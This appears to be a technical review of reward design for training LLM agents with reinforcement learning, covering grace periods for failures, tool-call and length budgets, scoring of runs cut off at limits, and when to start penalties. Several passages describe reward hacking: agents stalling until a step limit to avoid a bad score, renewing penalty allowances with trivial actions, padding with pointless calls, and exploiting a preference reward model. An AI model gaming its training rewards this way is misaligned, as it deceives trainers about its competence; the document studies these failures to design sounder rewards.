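Penalties for errors do the most harm while an agent still fails often, so a trainer may want to delay them. The delay can apply within each run, where the agent's first few mistakes go unpenalised, or within training, where the model practises for a while before the trainer penalises any mistakes. Either kind of delay is a *grace period*.

No published experiment appears to have trained the same LLM agent with different numbers of unpenalised failures, or to have started the same penalty at different points in training, so the evidence on both questions is indirect. The closest experiment is a controlled test of an allowance for tool calls. The remaining evidence comes from training recipes that leave some failures unpenalised and from reports of training runs that went wrong.

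### Free failures within a run

A grace period within a run can be defined as

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \times \max(0,\; F - k)$$

where $F$ is the number of failures in the run, $k$ is the number that are free, and $\lambda$ is the cost of each further failure. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in generalized advantage estimation.)

Suppose every attempt at a hard bug includes five failed commands or edits, and 30% of attempts succeed. Success is worth 1, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and an agent that stops immediately gets 0.

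| Free failures ($k$) | Penalty | Average reward for trying | Reward for an attempt that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |

If every failure is penalised, trying incurs a penalty of 0.5 for an average gain of 0.3, so the agent does better by stopping. With three unpenalised failures, the penalty falls to 0.2 and trying is worthwhile. The last column matters for GRPO because, when every run in a group fails, a run that quits immediately scores higher than a serious attempt unless all five failures are unpenalised.

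Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.04 would also reduce the penalty to 0.2, but a sixth failure would then add only 0.04, compared with the full 0.1 when the first three failures are unpenalised. The grace period allows for the failures that a normal attempt involves and still discourages the agent from failing indefinitely.

The average number of failures is not enough to choose $k$. If half of the attempts had no failures and half had ten, the average would still be five. With three free failures, the average penalty would be 0.35 instead of 0.2, and trying would no longer be worthwhile.

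### Using up the allowance

An agent isn't penalised for careless failures until it has used up its allowance. It might guess at an edit and learn from the tests that the guess was wrong, when reading the file would have been enough. This can be harmless, and in the six-step run the failed edit revealed the bug. But some failures do damage, such as deleting files, so an allowance should cover only failures that the agent can undo. An agent could also put several risky commands in one tool call, which a simple counter would record as a single failure.

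Another weakness of a renewable allowance is that the agent may find an easy way to renew it. *RoboHarness-RL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to control robot arms through tool calls, some of which only gather information, such as the position of an object. After a failed check, the first four of these information-gathering calls carry no penalty, but further ones are penalised as stalling. The allowance renews whenever the robot acts, so the agent could in principle move the arm slightly to get four more calls without penalty. A limit of 80 robot actions per run restricts how often it can do this.

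The agent must also be able to see how many penalty-free failures it has left. In the example with three penalty-free failures, five failures incur a total penalty of 0.2. An agent that cannot keep count learns to expect an average penalty of 0.04 per failure, as if the trainer had lowered $\lambda$, so it has no reason to become more careful after the third failure. A critic also cannot predict the return accurately without knowing whether the next failure will be penalised.

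An agent's history normally includes its past failures, but the surrounding software often shortens that history in long runs. The robot system therefore keeps a separate record of failed actions and their causes after summarising the steps around them. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves checkpoints and chooses which one to resume. On software tasks, the agent receives a count of its remaining turns each time it switches between choosing a checkpoint and working. Showing the count makes it easier for an agent to use up every free failure, but an agent can probably learn a fixed limit from experience anyway.

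### Allowances for tool calls and length

The controlled test comes from *Synthesize and Reward*. If the reference solution uses $n$ calls, the budget for tool calls and the penalty for exceeding it are

$$B = n + \lceil \beta n \rceil, \qquad \text{penalty} = \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\; n_{\text{calls}} - B)}{B}$$

With β = 0.5, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six. With β = 0, every call beyond the fourth adds to the penalty. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each setting and once with no penalty. The first two columns cover multi-turn tool-use benchmarks, and T-Eval tests separate skills such as planning and retrieval.

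| Penalty on tool calls | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond a budget with slack (β = 0.5) | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Beyond the reference number (β = 0) | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

On the multi-turn benchmarks, the penalty without slack did worse than no penalty, as we would expect if it discouraged useful calls. But the result is fragile, because the first score also fell from 29.0 to 22.6 when the team kept the slack but regenerated the training data with a different model. That drop is almost as large as the one without slack. The test also counts calls instead of failures, so it supports grace periods only by analogy.

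A trainer without a reference solution can use the agent's own past runs to decide how many tool calls to allow before a penalty. *LightSearcher* (2025) stores the fewest tool calls that have led to a correct answer to each question, and reduces the reward for calls beyond that number. The limit therefore falls as the agent finds correct answers with fewer calls. However, one lucky guess after a single search could set the limit too low for the agent to meet with a sensible search.

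Length penalties often have a similar threshold. *WebSeer* (2025), which trains a web search agent, applies

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le L_{\text{expect}}\\[4pt] -\dfrac{L - L_{\text{expect}}}{L_{\text{max}} - L_{\text{expect}}} & \text{if } L_{\text{expect}} < L \le L_{\text{max}}\\[6pt] -1 & \text{if } L > L_{\text{max}}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the length of the output. With thresholds of 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, for example, an output of 9,000 tokens loses 0.5. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses the same rule. The gradual slope gives the model some warning, whereas a sudden cut-off would treat 10,001 tokens very differently from 9,999.

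The threshold can also apply to each step. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), which trains agents to fix software bugs, penalises responses longer than 2,048 tokens and tool errors. Together, the two penalties can lower the advantage of that step's tokens by at most 0.25, and they are not applied to earlier steps.

### Runs that hit a limit

Many runs end because the agent ran out of steps or time, which doesn't show whether it was on the right track. A trainer can treat such a run as an ordinary failure, add an extra penalty, or leave it out of training.

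Excluding a run that hits the step limit avoids blaming good steps for an arbitrary limit, but it also lets the agent escape a bad score. Suppose one of four runs succeeds, one submits a wrong fix, and two reach the step limit. If the cut-off runs count as failures, the group mean is 0.25, and all three unsuccessful runs get −0.25. If the trainer excludes them, the mean is 0.5, the wrong submission gets −0.5, and the cut-off runs get nothing. An agent that doubts its fix would then do better to stall until it reaches the step limit. DAPO nevertheless reports that training became more stable when it ignored responses that hit the length limit. Exclusion is safest when the agent did not cause the interruption. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, for instance, software agents get no score when an infrastructure fault interrupts the final tests.

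The middle course is to give a cut-off run neither a success reward nor an extra penalty. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding agents that score 0 if they run out of time or steps and −0.1 if they quit before making a minimum number of tool calls. Reaching the limit scores higher than giving up immediately, which removes one incentive to stop early. An agent could still avoid the penalty by making just enough pointless calls before quitting.

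You, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SyncPlan*, take a similar approach with a model that writes joint plans for several characters in a video game. Their fixed penalties depend on how a plan fails:

| Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Characters wait for each other forever (deadlock) | 1.0 |
| The plan refers to something that doesn't exist | 0.3 |
| The instructions are malformed | Up to 0.1 |
| Time runs out | 0 |

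A plan that runs out of time still loses the success bonus of 0.45 and a reward for speed, but it keeps credit for the actions it completed. With the published weights, a plan of ideal length that times out after completing 80% of its actions scores 0.37, whereas the same plan would score −0.63 if it ended in deadlock.

This distinction makes sense because a deadlock is a flaw in the plan, whereas a plan that times out may be sound and need more time. But the deadlock detector checks only for characters waiting on one another, so a plan in which a character waits for an event that never happens can time out without penalty even though it is flawed. Reinforcement learning raised success in the game *Honor of Kings* from 79.0% to 86.3%, but You and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the timeout rule.

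The *TreeFlex* experiments show what can go wrong when a reward ignores unfinished work. One comparison agent, a version of the earlier system FoldAgent, earned a reward during training only if it fixed the bug and called a "finish" command, but the final test counted any working fix.

| Result on the final test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug and called "finish" | 31.5% | 40.8% |
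| Fixed the bug without calling "finish" | 18.1% | 4.4% |
| Total | 49.5% | 45.2% |

Training taught the agent to finish properly, but the trained agent fixed fewer bugs overall. The same training would count as an improvement if users could rely only on work the agent had marked as finished. How to score a cut-off run therefore depends partly on whether anyone can use the work done before the cut-off.

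### Which runs should pay for their mistakes?

A trainer can also charge for failures only when the run eventually succeeds. In *WebSeer*, an agent may submit several answers, and a final answer with score $r$ after $T$ submissions earns

$$r \times \alpha^T$$

With α = 0.9, a correct first answer earns 0.90 and a correct third answer earns 0.73. Failed attempts therefore only reduce the reward for a later success. The method gives the whole run one reward, whereas Kevin credited each draft for later improvements. After two wrong answers, the agent can still earn 0.73 by submitting again, and it loses nothing if that answer is wrong. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 for each wrong submission and a reward of 1 for success, trying again would raise the expected reward only if the chance of success were above about 9%.

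TreeFlex applies this principle to individual steps. Only successful runs incur step penalties, which are 1 for a malformed or rejected tool call and, in research tasks, 0.2 for a search outside the current instructions. The advantage of a step is

$$A = \frac{\text{clip}(R + Q,\, 0,\, 1) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R$ is the run's outcome reward and $Q$ is 0 or the negative of the penalty. If two of four runs succeed, an ordinary step in a successful run gets +1, an out-of-scope search gets +0.6, and a rejected tool call gets −1. Every step in a failed run gets −1, whether or not it contained an error.

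Failures are therefore never penalised on tasks the model never solves, and the model gains nothing by giving up. But it also cannot learn from a group of failed runs to stop making invalid calls, even though a program could easily detect such calls.

TreeFlex fixed 54.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified after training, compared with 43.3% for the standard FoldAgent. But it had already fixed 51.1% before training, so most of its lead came from the way it searches. Li and colleagues did not test the penalty rule separately.

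Clay and colleagues do the reverse in their work on maths problems, deducting 0.3 for repeating earlier steps only if the model fails to reach the exact answer. Their scoring gives partial credit for intermediate steps, so an unsuccessful model can gain by repeating steps that earned credit before. If the answer is right, repetition earns nothing extra. The total reward cannot fall below 0, so a model with no partial credit loses nothing by making a messy attempt. Such a floor is another way to ensure that giving up does not score higher than trying.

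Penalties can also stop before a failed run ends. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) sets a boundary within each failed robot run and removes the negative credit after it. For example, once a robot has knocked a hammer off the table, its next movements probably don't explain the failure. Across seven tasks, the method kept 33–59% of the original negative weight. A grace period at the start of a run would instead spare the early steps, which may include the decisive mistake.

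### Starting the penalty later in training

The same penalty has a different effect on a model that has had more practice. In this invented example, every failure, including the first, reduces the reward by 0.1.

| Stage of training | Chance of success | Failures per run | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 5 | −0.2 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 4 | +0.1 |
| Late | 0.7 | 2 | +0.5 |

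Penalising failures from the beginning gives the model an incentive to stop trying in the first stage, so it may never reach the second. If the penalty starts in the middle stage instead, the model always does better by trying.

Moonshot AI delayed the penalty for long answers when training Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in early 2025, because preliminary experiments suggested that it could slow early learning. The team trained first without the penalty and then applied it at a constant strength. However, most of an agent's errors are not about length.

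Early errors can lead a model to stop using tools even without a penalty. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), an agent learning to use code kept hitting missing imports, undefined variables and indentation errors, and soon switched to reasoning in text. The remedy was to reward tool calls, with the reward weighted more heavily early in training than later. ToRL's model, by contrast, was rewarded only for correct answers and wrote more code over time. Delaying penalties may therefore be enough for a model that already gets some benefit from its tools, while a weaker one may also need a reward for using them.

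Partial credit can also soften penalties early in training. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) multiplies the score for a tool call by a factor for correct formatting, so a small mistake early in training can reduce the whole reward to almost nothing. To prevent this, it gives partial credit for calls that resemble the correct one. *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards basic behaviour first and answer quality afterward. It also scores short answers by how closely they match the correct answer, instead of marking them simply right or wrong.

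A penalty can instead start strong and fade, as in RLVP. This works well for forbidden actions, which a sensible attempt can avoid from the start. It works poorly for ordinary errors because the penalty is strongest when errors are most common, which makes the inaction trap more likely. Once the penalty has faded, the agent may also return to a forbidden action if it helps earn the outcome reward.

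### A search over reward functions

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions for school maths problems. They tested each by adding it to three fixed rewards for correct answers and formatting, then training Llama-3.2-3B for 500 steps. They ranked the results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model answers wrongly or gives no readable answer. The fixed rewards alone reached 0.609. Three of the additions caused a collapse:

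| Added reward | F1 | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| +5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, less for longer reasoning | 0.059 | To write almost no reasoning and guess |
| −1 if the correct answer appears in the reasoning, otherwise +1 | 0.105 | To avoid the correct number and guess |
| +3 for 100–400 characters of reasoning, otherwise −1 | 0.172 | To stop before solving harder problems |

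Ahmadi and colleagues blame aggressive penalties with no correctness gate, which applied whether or not the answer was right. In their view, these penalties dominated training before the model had found a good strategy. This explanation fits the second and third rewards but not the worst one, a bonus that only correct answers could earn. A reward can also work without a gate. The best single reward, with an F1 of 0.787, counted lines of reasoning without checking the answer and subtracted 1 if there were none.

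A better explanation may be that all three failures discouraged something the model needed to solve the problem. The third is a length threshold set too low, since harder problems take more than 400 characters to work through.

The search did not test different start times for the rewards, so it provides no direct evidence about timing. A later start might have helped with the bonus for short reasoning, because a model that already solves problems can learn to be brief. It would probably only have postponed the damage from the other two rewards, which penalise good reasoning at any stage.

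### Adding penalties as bad habits appear

Some failures are hard to foresee, so a trainer cannot penalise them from the start. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, which generates penalties during training. The paper tests it on clinical counselling and creative writing, where the main reward came from a model trained on human preferences.

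In Dynalize, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses every five training steps and looks for bad habits that the reward favours. It can add one penalty at a time, such as one for asking several questions at once. A judge then checks every response and subtracts 0.5 for each active penalty that applies. Dynalize drops a penalty when the habit no longer appears in the sample.

The table compares 200 steps of training with and without these penalties. The benchmarks are MindEval for counselling, scored from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench for writing, scored from 0 to 100. The late scores are averages over steps 150–200.

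| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Writing, best | Writing, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the preference reward kept rising while response quality fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covered that opening.

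Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common persisted at a low rate until the end. Later penalties do not explain this, because penalties for three of the most persistent habits began between steps 5 and 47, while those for several that vanished quickly began after step 150. How common a habit has become may therefore matter more than how long training has run. That would fit the formula from Liu and colleagues, in which GRPO corrects very common actions only weakly.

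Baldo and colleagues also used the habits they had found to retrain the reward model, adding about 15,000 pairs of good and bad replies. The counselling model still learned to exploit the retrained reward model, mostly in new ways. A fixed list of penalties could fail for the same reason, although the team did not compare Dynalize with penalties that applied from the start. Their experiments involved conversation and writing, not long tasks with tools.

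### The case for penalising early

Failures that go unpenalised can quickly become common. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, describes a run that received the full reward of 1.0 at training step 93 even though the system had rejected 90 tool calls over its 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 runs in one set of tasks contained rejected calls, which affected 94.3% of the agents' turns. The paper attributes this to a judge that was too lenient about invalid calls.

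They went back to the model from step 70 rather than trying to train the habit away, and added a penalty of 0.1 for each formatting error, with a minimum reward of 0. Ten errors could now cancel a full reward. The problem returned at step 146, so they went back to step 130, cut the turn limit from 150 to 50, and reduced the number of tokens. Training then remained stable until at least step 270.

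This case supports penalising malformed calls early, since an agent almost never needs to make them. It is weaker evidence that late penalties fail, because the team restarted from an earlier model each time. Training can sometimes remove an established habit, as MONA did with an agent that began by blocking the camera in every run. The *Maco-RL* penalty was not enough by itself, since the second collapse happened while it was in use.

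Training on demonstrations can sometimes get an agent past the error-prone phase before reinforcement learning begins. The robot agent in *RoboHarness-RL* first learned from several hundred successful demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 1.8% to 57.8% on one benchmark and from 20.0% to 31.2% on another. Only then did it go through reinforcement learning, with penalties for stalling and invalid calls, which raised success to 73.3% and 44.0%. On the second benchmark, the share of repeated calls fell from about 10% to under 3%. The reward for success may explain much of that improvement, but if the penalties had applied when the agent succeeded only 1.8% of the time, even small ones could have made it better for the agent to do nothing.
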